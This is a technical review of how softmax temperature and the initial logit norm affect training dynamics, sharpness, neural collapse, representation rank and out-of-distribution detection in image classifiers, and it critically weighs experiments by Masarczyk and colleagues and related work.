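They measured the second route in the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 2048 units, trained with a learning rate of 0.05 and without momentum or weight decay. At each layer they computed the cosine similarity between the top 15 singular vectors of the weights and those of the input activations.

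In the high-temperature network, the leading singular vectors aligned across several layers early in training. Around epoch 8, two more singular values began to grow as the top three vectors aligned. After 50 epochs, alignment was still concentrated in the leading few vectors, and the others remained nearly orthogonal. The baseline network showed negligible alignment throughout. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, alignment was instead strongest in the final layer, but the high-temperature network again aligned much more than the baseline.

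When several layers align, their stretches multiply, so a modest advantage per layer for the strongest direction becomes a large one in the logits. Ignoring the activation functions, nine aligned matrices that each stretch one direction by a factor of 1.5 and another by 1.1 enlarge the first 38-fold and the second 2.4-fold.

A simple explanation for the alignment is how far the weights have to move. For example, a ten-class readout with PyTorch's default weights might receive a hidden vector of length 32, as in a network of width 2048 with normalisation before the last ReLU. At $T=1$, a readout update parallel to this vector gives the correct class a lead of 6.8 when its Frobenius norm is only 11 per cent of the initial readout's. At $T=100$, the same confidence requires an update 11 times as large as the initial readout. The random weights therefore still dominate at $T=1$ and hide the aligned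 part, whereas at $T=100$ the update dominates and its alignment with the data shows in the singular vectors of the whole matrix. Growth in the hidden layers can provide some of the lead, but the total change in the weights is still much larger at high temperature.

### Why a temperature of $T$ differs from a readout $T$ times smaller

Changing the temperature affects training differently from changing the logit norm. Masarczyk and colleagues call the two functionally equivalent, which is correct for the probabilities that a fixed network computes.

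Compare two networks with identical hidden layers. One has the readout $W$ and temperature $T$, while the other has the readout $V = W/T$ and temperature 1. Both apply softmax to $Wh/T$, so they start with the same probabilities $p$. Their gradients with respect to the hidden vector are

$$\frac1T\,W^\top(p-q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^\top(p-q),$$

which are equal because $V = W/T$. Every hidden layer therefore receives the same first gradient in both networks.

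The readouts differ. In the network with a temperature, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $(p-q)h^\top/T$, so one step of SGD (stochastic gradient descent) changes $W$ by $-\eta(p-q)h^\top/T$. The softmax sees the effective readout $W/T$, and that changes by

$$-\frac{\eta}{T^2}\,(p-q)h^\top.$$

In the network with the small readout, a gradient step changes the readout $V$ by $-\eta(p-q)h^\top$. In the network with the temperature, the effective readout $V/T$ learns $T^2$ times more slowly, because the gradient is $T$ times smaller and the changed logits are divided by $T$ again. With $\|h\|^2 = 1024$ and a learning rate of 0.01, one readout step on a single example gives the correct class a logit lead of about 10 in the network with the small readout, and about 0.001 in the network with the temperature at $T = 100$.

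The square also appears in the theory of Agarwala and colleagues. As long as the network behaves linearly around its initial weights, its scaled logits follow the same path at every temperature if $\eta/T^2$ is held fixed. Temperature therefore slows the readout's and the hidden layers' contributions to the scaled logits by the same factor. A small readout slows only the hidden layers' contribution, so the readout does more of the early learning.

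The mismatch depends on the optimiser and the loss scaling. Each entry in this table is the size of the first update for a network at temperature $T$, relative to the first update for the network whose readout is $T$ times smaller.

| Training at temperature $T$ | Effective readout update | Hidden-layer update |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $1/T^2$ | 1 |
| SGD, loss multiplied by $T$ | $1/T$ | $T$ |
| SGD, loss multiplied by $T^2$ | 1 | $T^2$ |
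| Adam | $1/T$ | 1 |
| SGD, readout learning rate multiplied by $T^2$ | 1 | 1 |

*Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* multiplies the loss by $T$, which corresponds to the second row for SGD. Under Adam, multiplying the loss by a constant has almost no effect. Only the last row matches the small readout exactly, and the match persists throughout training. With weight decay, the match also requires dividing the readout's decay coefficient by $T^2$, because each SGD step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times that coefficient. Without either correction, decay shrinks both readouts by the same fraction per step, but the high-temperature readout grows much more slowly.

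Using temperature to imitate a small initial logit norm therefore also changes the learning speed. Outside ImageNet, Masarczyk and colleagues gave their high-temperature networks the same hyperparameters as the baselines. At $T=100$ under SGD, the effective readout then learns 10,000 times more slowly than a readout whose small weights produce the same initial logits. Their experiments show signs of this slowdown. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 failed to train at $T=1000$ with the baseline settings, and for ImageNet they changed the learning rate and the number of epochs to compensate.

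One of their experiments supports treating the two as interchangeable. When they used temperature to give fully connected networks with different initialisations the same initial logit norm, the networks ended with nearly identical ranks. But the initialisations differed in every layer, so the experiment did not isolate the readout. A cleaner comparison would train three networks: one at temperature $T$, one with a readout $T$ times smaller, and one at temperature $T$ with a readout learning rate $T^2$ times higher. Without weight decay, the last two should coincide, and any gap between them and the first would measure the effect of how fast the readout learns.

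There is direct evidence that how fast the readout learns affects when abilities appear. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens from the same initial weights, varying only the readout's learning rate (0.25, 1 or 4 times the standard value). With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier, and the model's predictions caught up sooner with the information that a linear classifier could extract from its hidden states. The final loss barely changed.

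Pythia-1B, an open language model, also illustrates the gap. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", its hidden state after 1,000 steps favours "is" when decoded with the readout from that step, but the correct "are" when decoded with the final readout. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. A slow readout can therefore make a network appear to have learned less than its hidden layers have. The small models were each run only once, over a 16-fold range of learning rates, so the result does not show that a 10,000-fold slowdown would be equally harmless.

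### Lazy and rich training

Training is lazy when the outputs change while the hidden features barely move, and rich when the features change substantially. Dividing the network's raw output $f$ by a fixed constant $\gamma$ controls which of these happens. If $\gamma = 0.01$, a change of 0.01 in $f$ changes the scaled output $f/\gamma$ by 1, so tiny weight changes can fit the data. If $\gamma = 1000$, $f$ has to change by 1000 for the same change in output, so the weights have to move a long way. Under cross-entropy, $\gamma$ is a softmax temperature.

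Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ in networks with muP scaling. They subtracted each network's initial output, so every network started with logits of exactly zero. Their results therefore show the multiplier's effect at a fixed initial logit norm.

They explain their results with a chain of $L$ linear units that share one weight $w$, starting at $w=1$. Its centred output is $(w^L-1)/\gamma$ and its target is 1 under squared error, so training ends at

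$$w_* = (1+\gamma)^{1/L}.$$

The curvature of the loss at that point is $L^2w_*^{2L-2}/\gamma^2$, and gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. For $L = 5$ this gives:

| $\gamma$ | Final weight | Curvature | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.002 | 254,000 | 0.000008 |
| 1 | 1.149 | 76 | 0.026 |
| 1000 | 3.98 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

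When $\gamma$ is small, $w_*$ stays near 1 and the curvature is about $L^2/\gamma^2$, so the learning rate scales as $\gamma^2$. When $\gamma$ is large, $w_*$ is about $\gamma^{1/L}$ and the curvature is about $L^2\gamma^{-2/L}$, so the learning rate scales as $\gamma^{2/L}$. In full-size networks, the best learning rate followed both scaling laws, where $L$ is the number of weight matrices.

The second law, under which the usable learning rate grows as $\gamma^{2/L}$ in the rich regime, is easy to miss in deep networks because the growth is so slow. With ten weight matrices, raising $\gamma$ a thousandfold raises the usable rate only fourfold. Agarwala and colleagues had found that the best learning rate for wide residual networks was proportional to $T$, and that training became unstable at high temperature. Under the $\gamma^{2/L}$ law, a rate proportional to $T$ grows much too fast. Atanasov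 and colleagues say their scaling let them reach far larger multipliers without instability.

At small $\gamma$ the two findings agree more closely. Under cross-entropy, learning rates between about $\gamma^2$ and $\gamma$ produced the catapult effect, and training still recovered. Because the error signal is bounded, an overshooting weight returns in steps of fixed size, about $\eta L/\gamma$, and training diverges only when those steps are of order one. The largest workable rate is therefore proportional to $\gamma$, as in the linear rule. Bounded errors also let wide networks tolerate controlled logit divergence. Under squared error, catapults occurred only in a narrow band of learning rates near $\gamma^2$.

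The learning rate also has a lower limit. In the rich regime the features change noticeably within $t$ steps only if the rate is at least about $\gamma/t$, and the loss usually starts to fall on the same timescale. Setting this lower limit equal to the upper limit $\gamma^{2/L}$ gives the largest multiplier at which the network can train in $t$ steps, roughly $t^{L/(L-2)}$. For five weight matrices ($L = 5$) and 1,000 steps, that is about $10^5$.

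The experiments covered fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers, trained with plain SGD on streams of data that never repeated an example. The streams included five million generated CIFAR-like images. At large $\gamma$ the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. During the plateau the hidden features aligned with the task. The early loss curves for different large values of $\gamma$ coincided when plotted against $\eta t/\gamma$. Late in training, at the best learning rates, the loss curves also agreed, and the networks had learned similar functions.

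With enough training steps, networks with large $\gamma$ matched or beat those with $\gamma = 1$, though raising $\gamma$ beyond a certain point brought little further gain. With too few steps, accuracy fell again at large $\gamma$. Earlier studies that reused a finite dataset had found that very rich training degraded performance, and Atanasov and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of fresh data. Their results support large $\gamma$ for long training runs on plentiful data, but leave open how well it works on a small dataset.

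Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training of two-layer linear networks exactly for whitened inputs and squared error. They found that the relative scale of the two layers affects training, as does the overall scale. If the network is written as $W_2W_1$, then $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ stays constant during training, as in the deeper linear networks, so an initial imbalance between the layers persists.

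For example, suppose that a network has a single pair of singular values, with the readout starting at zero, the first layer at 2, and a target output of 1. Because the difference between their squares is conserved, the first layer ends at 2.06 and the readout at 0.49, so the first layer changes by only 3 per cent. If the first layer starts at 0.1 instead, both values end near 1 and the first layer grows tenfold. Both networks start with an output of exactly zero, but only the second undergoes rich training. Shrinking the readout while leaving the earlier layers large can therefore push a network towards lazy training, where most of the learning happens in the readout, while raising the temperature pushes it towards rich training.

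### Output scale and sharpness

Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, given by the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the matrix of second derivatives. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below $2/\lambda$.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, tested how the length of the initial output vector affects sharpness early in training. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, using a fixed multiplier to set the length. Sharpness fell in the first steps at lengths of 0.5 and above, but rose quickly at a length of 0.1. For comparison, the initial output of a standard ten-class network has a length of about 3, and the one-hot targets have a length of 1.

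A two-layer linear model with one input and one output explains the direction of the change. Let $f$ be its output, $y$ its target, $m$ its width and $\tau$ the trace of its second-derivative matrix, which here serves as a measure of curvature. For an input of 1, one step of gradient descent changes $\tau$ by

$$\frac{\eta\,(f-y)^2}{m}\left(\eta\,\tau - \frac{4f}{f-y}\right).$$

If the initial output is zero, the second term vanishes and the curvature rises at any learning rate. If $f$ is far above the target, the fraction is close to 4 and the curvature falls as long as $\eta\tau < 4$. Reducing an output that is too large shrinks the weights, which makes the output less sensitive to further changes in them. Increasing an output that is too small has the opposite effect.

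The switch from rising to falling sharpness came between output lengths of 0.1 and 0.5, well below the targets' length of 1. It may come this early because a random output vector is mostly perpendicular to its target, and the perpendicular part has to shrink even if the whole vector is shorter than the target.

Setting the last layer to zero, or subtracting the initial output, removed the early fall in sharpness. In these networks, the loss began to catapult at a learning rate of about $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the initial sharpness, regardless of depth and width. In standard networks, the threshold was a larger multiple of $1/\lambda$ for deeper and narrower networks. A zero last layer also starts training in a flatter region, which allows a larger absolute learning rate.

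The fixed-length experiments used only squared error, whose targets have a definite size. Cross-entropy has no such target, so a large logit has to shrink only if it is wrong. Kalra and Barkeshli did find an early fall in sharpness under cross-entropy for standard networks, but the measurements were noisier.

The main result also holds in the wider sweep by Atanasov and colleagues. In lazy networks, the curvature hardly changed during training under squared error, and ten large eigenvalues stood out, one for each class. In rich networks, sharpness grew to about $2/\eta$ as the loss left its plateau, and many eigenvalues became large. Curvature also grows in the one-weight chain. At $\gamma = 1000$ and $L=5$, the part that comes from the output's sensitivity to the weight rises from 0.000025 at the start of training to 1.6 at the end. A learning rate that seems safe given a rich network's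 initial curvature can therefore be far too high later.

### Does a large output scale delay generalisation?

Some networks fit their training data early but reach good accuracy on new data only much later, a delay known as grokking. One explanation connects it to lazy training. With a large output multiplier, which corresponds to a small $\gamma$ or a low temperature, the network first fits the training set with its initial random features. If those features suit the task badly, accuracy on new data stays low until the features change. Atanasov and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues (2024) with showing that the strength of feature learning plays a key role in grokking. The title of the 2024 paper describes grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training.

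The timescales that Agarwala and colleagues derive support this mechanism. With learning rate $\eta$, the scaled logits need about $T^2/\eta$ steps to change by order one, while the features need about $T/\eta$ steps, or $1/T$ times as many, to change enough to affect learning. At a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies the logits by 100, the network can fit easy training data in about a hundredth of the time its features take to start affecting learning. At a temperature of 100, the theory predicts that the features change long before the network fits the data.

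Cross-entropy should lengthen the delay further. With two classes, the error signal is about 11,000 times smaller when the correct class's logit is 10 higher on every training example than when the two logits are equal. The features can then change only very slowly, unless weight decay or something else moves the weights.

These arguments concern the multiplier, not the initial logits. In the same theory, a larger initial logit norm delays the start of learning but has little influence on when the features change. Subtracting the initial output from a lazy network would make its first predictions uniform, but the network would stay lazy. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since networks with different initial norms at a fixed temperature had similar accuracy late in training. However, very large initial norms lowered the final test accuracy rather than delaying it.

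The sweep over $\gamma$ by Atanasov and colleagues cannot settle the question, because its networks were trained on each example only once. They had no fixed training set to memorise, so no gap could open between training and test accuracy. The long plateau at large $\gamma$ is also a different phenomenon, because the loss is high on both old and new data and the plateau occurs in rich networks, not lazy ones.

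There is therefore a plausible mechanism by which a large output multiplier can delay generalisation on a small, fixed dataset, but little support for the claim that large initial logits do so by themselves. An experiment to separate the two would need a finite dataset on which grokking occurs and four kinds of network, with a high or low multiplier and with or without the initial output subtracted. If the multiplier causes the delay, most of the delay should remain when the initial output is subtracted.

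## What the initial logit norm does to the learned representation

Two classifiers can reach the same test accuracy even if one spreads its hidden vectors over many independent directions and the other keeps them almost entirely within a few. Masarczyk and colleagues argue that a small initial logit norm leads to the second, low-rank kind of representation. However, most of their experiments change the softmax temperature instead of the initial logits, and later work shows that depth alone can also produce low rank.

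### Neural collapse and rank C − 1

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020, a pattern that appears in classifiers that keep training after they fit every training example. The last hidden vectors of each class move towards their class average. Once the overall average is subtracted, the class averages have equal length and the same angle between every pair, and that angle is as large as possible for the number of classes. The rows of the readout line up with these vectors, so the network in effect picks the class whose average is nearest.

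For $C$ classes, the cosine between any two centred class averages is $-1/(C-1)$. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle and the cosine is $-0.5$. With 100 classes, the cosine is about $-0.01$, so any two averages are almost at right angles.

The rank of the logits follows from these angles. Let $K$ be the matrix whose rows are the centred class averages, scaled to unit length. Then

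$$KK^\top = \frac{C}{C-1}\,I - \frac{1}{C-1}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Every row of this matrix sums to zero, so it sends $\mathbf 1$ to zero, and it stretches every vector perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$ by the same factor. It therefore has $C-1$ equal singular values and one that is zero. Under neural collapse every column of the logits matrix is a multiple of a column of $KK^\top$, so the logits have rank $C-1$, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

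A rank of $C-1$, such as 99 on CIFAR-100, shows only that the network uses every direction softmax can respond to, and does not prove neural collapse. The other direction is the sum of the logits, which SGD barely changes, so only a small remnant of the initial weights remains there.

### Rank-deficit bias

Masarczyk and colleagues found classifiers whose logits had a rank far below $C-1$, and called this rank-deficit bias. It appeared early in training, with data augmentation, and in networks that never fitted all their training examples. Neural collapse normally needs long training without augmentation, in a network that fits all its training examples.

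The experiments used a fully connected network, VGG-19 and several ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of those classes. Each result is averaged over three random seeds. The baselines used a temperature of $T=1$, and the networks labelled "low logit norm" used a higher one. Raising the temperature also makes the readout learn more slowly than small readout weights would.

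One of the three measures they used to compare the networks is the solution rank, which is the numerical rank of the logits matrix, or the number of its singular values above a threshold. They used PyTorch's default threshold, which for 50,000 images in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.6 per cent of the largest singular value. The measured rank can therefore fall because the largest singular value has grown, even if the small ones have not shrunk.

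Effective depth is the position of the first layer whose linear probe reaches 99 per cent of the last layer's accuracy, as a share of all layers. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations of one layer. A low effective depth means that the later layers add almost nothing to probe accuracy.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation loss is the relative drop in accuracy from the best layer to the last when the same probes are applied to a different dataset. That dataset was SVHN (photographs of house numbers) for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-100 for the ImageNet-1k networks.

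| Network and training data | Effective depth | OOD loss | Solution rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% → 67% | 29% → 54% | 9 → 9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 100% → 83% | 19% → 50% | 99 → 59 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 100% → 68% | 16% → 51% | 99 → 72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 100% → 78% | 5% → 50% | 99 → 27 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-1k | 100% → 82% | 5% → 23% | 512 → 122 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 100% → 78% | 5% → 22% | 947 → 128 |

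Each cell gives the baseline first and the high-temperature network second. The baseline ResNet-34 on ImageNet-1k stops at 512 because its last hidden layer has 512 units.

The direction of the effect is the same in every row, but the exact figures are less certain. In a separate temperature sweep, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 had these results:

| Temperature | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
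| Solution rank | 99 | 99 | 90 | 61 |
| OOD loss | 12% | 37% | 49% | 50% |

The main comparison uses a rank of 72, which matches none of these settings, and its baseline has an OOD loss of 16 per cent, compared with 12 per cent here.

The sweep also shows that OOD loss can rise without a fall in logit rank. At $T=10$ the OOD loss had already tripled while the logits still had full rank. On CIFAR-10 the logit rank of ResNet-18 stayed at 9 at every temperature, yet its OOD loss rose from 8 per cent at $T=1$ to 52 per cent at $T=1000$. A fall in logit rank therefore cannot be why the last layers transfer badly, and the cause more likely lies in the hidden layers.

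### From a few aligned directions to low-rank logits

Masarczyk and colleagues trace the loss of rank to the early alignment of a few singular vectors in high-temperature networks, which makes each aligned layer amplify the same few directions. With nine weight matrices and 50,000 images, a direction drops below the rank threshold if every layer stretches it less than 57 per cent as much as the leading direction. This calculation ignores the activation functions, and ReLU restores some rank at each layer. Masarczyk and colleagues consistently measured a much lower rank just before ReLU than just after it.

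Low-rank activations in turn restrict learning. Let $G_i$ be the matrix of gradients with respect to the weighted sums of layer $i$, with one column per example. The gradient with respect to that layer's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = G_i\,A_{i-1}^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} \le \operatorname{rank}A_{i-1}.$$

Every row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the activation vectors entering the layer. If those vectors span only five directions, the update also spans at most five, and the layer cannot learn to respond to a sixth. In the deeper layers of the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the numerical ranks of the activations and gradients fell together at high temperature but not at $T=1$.

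The bound applies to exact rank, but the experiments measured numerical rank. A direction below the threshold still contributes a small gradient, so the feedback slows its recovery but does not make it impossible.

A network with low-rank logits can still classify well because the loss depends on the softmax probabilities, which can have a higher rank than the logits. In a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the rank of the probability matrix rose quickly as the logit norm grew, while the rank of the logits stayed low. Masarczyk and colleagues reproduced the effect by scaling up random matrices of rank 1 to 5, which raised the rank of the softmax output.

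They also prove that logits of rank 2 are enough to produce a full-rank probability matrix for any number of classes. Rank 1 is too low for classification, because every example then puts the classes in one fixed order or its reverse, and only two classes can ever come first. With rank 2, the classes can sit at equal intervals around a circle. If an example of class $y$ has the logits

$$z_k = c\,\cos(\theta_k - \theta_y),$$

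the correct class always has the largest logit, and a large enough $c$ makes the prediction as confident as required.

A rank of 2 requires a much larger logit norm. With 100 classes on the circle, neighbouring classes have a cosine of 0.998, so the correct class leads by only $0.002c$. A probability of 99 per cent then requires a logit vector about 19,000 long, compared with about 9 under neural collapse. With ten classes the lengths are 62 and 6.4. These are lengths after division by the temperature, so a high temperature does not reduce the norm that a low rank requires. On the larger datasets, Masarczyk and colleagues measured ranks of 27 and above, far above 2.

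The weak point of the chain is that the evidence for its steps comes from different networks. The best evidence for alignment and for the fall in gradient rank comes from the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, but that network's logits kept rank 9 at both temperatures. The evidence for the fall in logit rank comes from ResNets with 100 or more classes.

### Changing the initial weights directly

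Three experiments on the same fully connected network tested how the initial logits affect the rank of the last hidden layer after training.

Masarczyk and colleagues first varied only the initialisation, using He's scheme, PyTorch's default and normal distributions with several values of $\sigma$. The final rank rose almost linearly with the initial logit norm. They then raised the temperature of the networks that started with larger logits so that all the initial norms matched, and the final ranks became nearly identical.

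Using temperature to match logit norms also matches the rank, but in one direction only. Lowering the temperature of a network with small initial weights to match the logit norm of a larger initialisation did not restore the rank. Masarczyk and colleagues explain that small initial weights reduce the rank of the hidden activations before training begins, and that the resulting low-rank gradients make the low rank hard to escape.

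Weight scale alone cannot have this effect in a ReLU network without biases. Shrinking all the weights multiplies each layer's activations by a constant, which leaves the numerical rank unchanged because the threshold shrinks too. With random biases, shrinking the weights can have this effect because the biases come to dominate the hidden vectors.

The asymmetry is evidence against the initial logit norm being the main cause, because two networks can start with the same norm and end with different ranks, depending on whether the norm comes from the weights or the temperature. The match at the low end would also occur if small weights and high temperature each lowered the rank separately.

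Under neural collapse with ten classes, the last hidden layer has a rank of about ten, so a low rank there need not be a rank deficit. A network whose hidden rank falls towards ten while its logits keep rank 9 is moving closer to neural collapse. The experiments show that small initial logits compress the hidden layer, but they do not test whether small initial logits reduce the rank of the logits below $C-1$.

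In the third experiment, adding layer normalisation prevented the collapse even though the logits were small. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that normalisation does not need to grow the logits to keep the rank up. This conclusion depends on where the normalisation layers were placed, which the paper does not specify. A layer norm directly before the readout would raise the logits by itself, giving $s \approx 0.45$ at width 2048 even with $\sigma = 0.01$. Normalisation throughout the hidden layers would keep the biases from dominating the signal from the image, which may be enough to explain why the collapse did not occur.

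Researchers have also found that normalisation directly affects representations in transformers. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) model token vectors as particles moving on a sphere and find that the placement of normalisation controls how fast the vectors cluster. This is a different kind of collapse, in which the tokens within a model become alike, so the result is only an analogy for image classifiers.

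VGG-19 starts with much smaller logits than the ResNets, and its baseline already resembled a collapsed network. On CIFAR-100 at $T=1$, its rank was 74, its effective depth 53 per cent and its OOD loss 69 per cent. Raising the temperature to 100 lowered the rank to 45 but left the other two measures unchanged.

Masarczyk and colleagues also lowered VGG-19's temperature until its initial logit norm on CIFAR-10 matched that of ResNet-18. This pushed the collapse into deeper layers, so a larger norm helped here, unlike in the fully connected network. The two architectures still learned different solutions. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that logit norms are useful for comparing models within one architecture but not across architectures.

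The 2025 title of Masarczyk and colleagues' paper attributes representation collapse to temperature. In 2026 they changed the subtitle to *How Logits Norm Drives Representation Collapse, Compression and Generalization*, but the experiments in the 2025 version support the older wording better.

### Recognising unfamiliar data

High-temperature networks transfer poorly to other data, but they seem to be better at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with NECO, which scores an image by how much of its hidden vector lies in the main directions of the training data.

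They report AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested against CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.7% → 77.0% | 77.8% → 87.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 62.4% → 76.4% | 74.0% → 86.2% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 92.4% → 94.0% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

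The ResNets improved a lot but were still poor detectors. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-18 wrongly accepted 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images before the change and 80 per cent after it. The vision transformer improved little, probably because its pretraining had already made it a good detector.

NECO works best when the average hidden vector of unfamiliar data is perpendicular to the class averages. High temperature brought networks closer to this condition. Masarczyk and colleagues compared many networks and found a clear negative relationship between how well a linear probe on the last hidden layer classified the other dataset and how well NECO detected that dataset as unfamiliar. A representation that discards information irrelevant to the training classes makes unfamiliar images easier to detect, but it also loses the information needed to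 classify them.

They call this a fundamental trade-off, which is too strong a claim for evidence from one detection method on a few similar datasets. They also measure the drop in OOD performance between layers of a single network, so a user could avoid much of it by taking features from an earlier layer.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, reach the opposite conclusion about detection for classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. In six of their eight datasets, the effective rank of the hidden features, which counts directions but gives weak ones less weight, was close to the number of classes. They argue that detection fails with such features because training removes the directions that would reveal a change of domain. Even when the change was extreme, the detectors could wrongly accept more than half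 of the unfamiliar images at the same 95 per cent threshold.

The paper's remedy adds a second training objective. A ResNet-50 also learns to reproduce the features of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, with the parts that separate the classes removed. This raised the effective rank from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images and from 4.5 to 47 on yoga poses. Averaged over the datasets, the false acceptance rate for images from other domains fell by 11 to 13 percentage points with three detection methods. Detection of unseen classes from the same domain stayed the same or improved slightly.

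These results conflict, because one set of experiments improved detection by compressing the features and the other by expanding them. Differences between the detection methods explain only part of the disagreement. Yang, Kar and colleagues found that unfamiliar images usually had more of their hidden vector outside the class directions, the kind of signal NECO uses. But ViM uses that signal too, and it was one of the methods that did badly before they applied their remedy.

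Their remedy also differs from a change of temperature because it adds information from a second model. Training at several temperatures on single-domain data and scoring the results with both kinds of detector would show whether compression helps only when the training images are already varied.

### Depth lowers the rank without a small start

A network can end up with low-rank logits for reasons unrelated to temperature. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues study a stack of linear layers on top of freely trainable hidden vectors, trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Low-rank matrices lose less of their norm when multiplied together, so a deep stack favours low rank.

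They prove that neural collapse is no longer the best solution once the stack has two layers and at least six classes, or three or more layers and at least four classes. The best solution is the one that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights. Neural collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still settle there. As the number of layers goes to infinity, the best of the solutions with a symmetric form places the classes at equal intervals around a circle. This is the same rank-2 arrangement that lets softmax work with the fewest directions.

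Their analysis of the early dynamics does give the initial scale a role. For a special initialisation in which only the singular values of the logits change, each small singular value $a$ grows approximately as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{2L/(L+1)},$$

where $L$ is the number of weight matrices in the stack. At $L=1$ all the singular values grow at the same relative rate. At $L=3$ the exponent is 1.5, so a singular value four times as large grows twice as fast relative to its size, and any initial inequality widens.

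Smaller initial singular values give the inequality between them more time to widen. Suppose that $L = 3$ and one singular value starts twice as large as another. If they start at 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio has risen from 2 to about 5 by the time the larger one reaches 0.1. If they start at 0.0001 and 0.00005, it has risen to about 200 by the same point. Neural collapse, which requires equal singular values, is unstable until their sum exceeds $\frac{L-1}{L+1}(C-1)$ in the model's units, and this threshold rises with depth. Depth and small logits therefore both favour unequal singular values in this model.

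Width has the opposite effect. Garrod and colleagues prove that when a very wide network starts from small random weights, its logits first move towards neural collapse, growing almost equally in all $C-1$ directions. This seems to contradict the claim that small initial logits lower the rank, but the two results may apply to different networks.

The squared singular values of a random readout with ten classes and 2048 hidden units differ by a factor of at most about 1.3. With 100 classes and 512 units, as in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the factor is about 7, which leaves much more inequality for depth to amplify. This is consistent with high temperature lowering the logit rank on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, though no experiment has varied the width to test this.

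Garrod and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-20 with extra fully connected ReLU layers before the output. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the effective rank of the average logits for each class fell with the number of these layers and generally rose with their width. The effect was stronger on MNIST. Across 45 MNIST models, a lower rank tended to go with worse test performance, although some networks with a low rank generalised well.

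They also note that neural collapse was weakest in VGG among the networks that Papyan, Han and Donoho tested, most of which had residual connections. They suggest that residual connections may protect against low rank, which would be an alternative explanation for VGG-19's low rank that doesn't involve the initial logits. This explanation is probably incomplete, because lowering VGG-19's temperature raised its effective logit norm and pushed the collapse into deeper layers without any change to the architecture.

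### Does the initial scale change the end point?

Training might eventually erase the effect of the initial scale, as it does in a model that Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved in *How are linear representations learned?* Their network sees objects that vary in shape and colour. The direction from circles to squares in its representation may differ between red and blue objects, and the cosine between the two directions measures how consistently the network represents shape.

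In a two-layer linear network with squared error, a penalty on the readout and a readout that is always at its optimum, the final cosine depends only on the data:

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ measure how strong the interaction between shape and colour is relative to shape, in the inputs and the targets respectively. If $\nu_x \nu_y = 1/16$, the cosine ends at 0.6 from any starting scale.

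When the initial weights are small, the strong shape signal grows long before the interaction does, so the cosine rises almost to 1 before it falls back. The time it spends near 1 grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the initial scale, so if the initial weights are very small, the cosine can stay there for an entire practical training run. Small ResNets trained on images of coloured shapes showed part of this pattern. Over 20 random seeds, the highest cosine reached in the last layer decreased as the scale of the initial weights increased.

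While the cosine is high, the representation also uses fewer directions, because the interaction has hardly developed. This low rank is useful and temporary. If rank-deficit bias were the same phenomenon, longer training would remove it. Masarczyk and colleagues trained for 100 to 164 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and did not test whether the missing directions return later.

In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained classifiers with cross-entropy and then with squared error and weight decay. When Rupa multiplied the last hidden features by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, their average length returned to the same value. Depth, width and weight decay mostly changed how quickly the network reached that length, while the activation function changed the length itself.

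These results are consistent with the finding that initial scale affects the final rank, because squared error with a penalty on the weights has a definite best scale to return to, while cross-entropy without such a penalty has none. Under cross-entropy, once the network fits every example, a direction that lags behind the others almost stops growing. After 600 epochs of cross-entropy alone, Rupa's networks had not reached neural collapse, and their hidden vectors were about ten times longer than at collapse under squared error.

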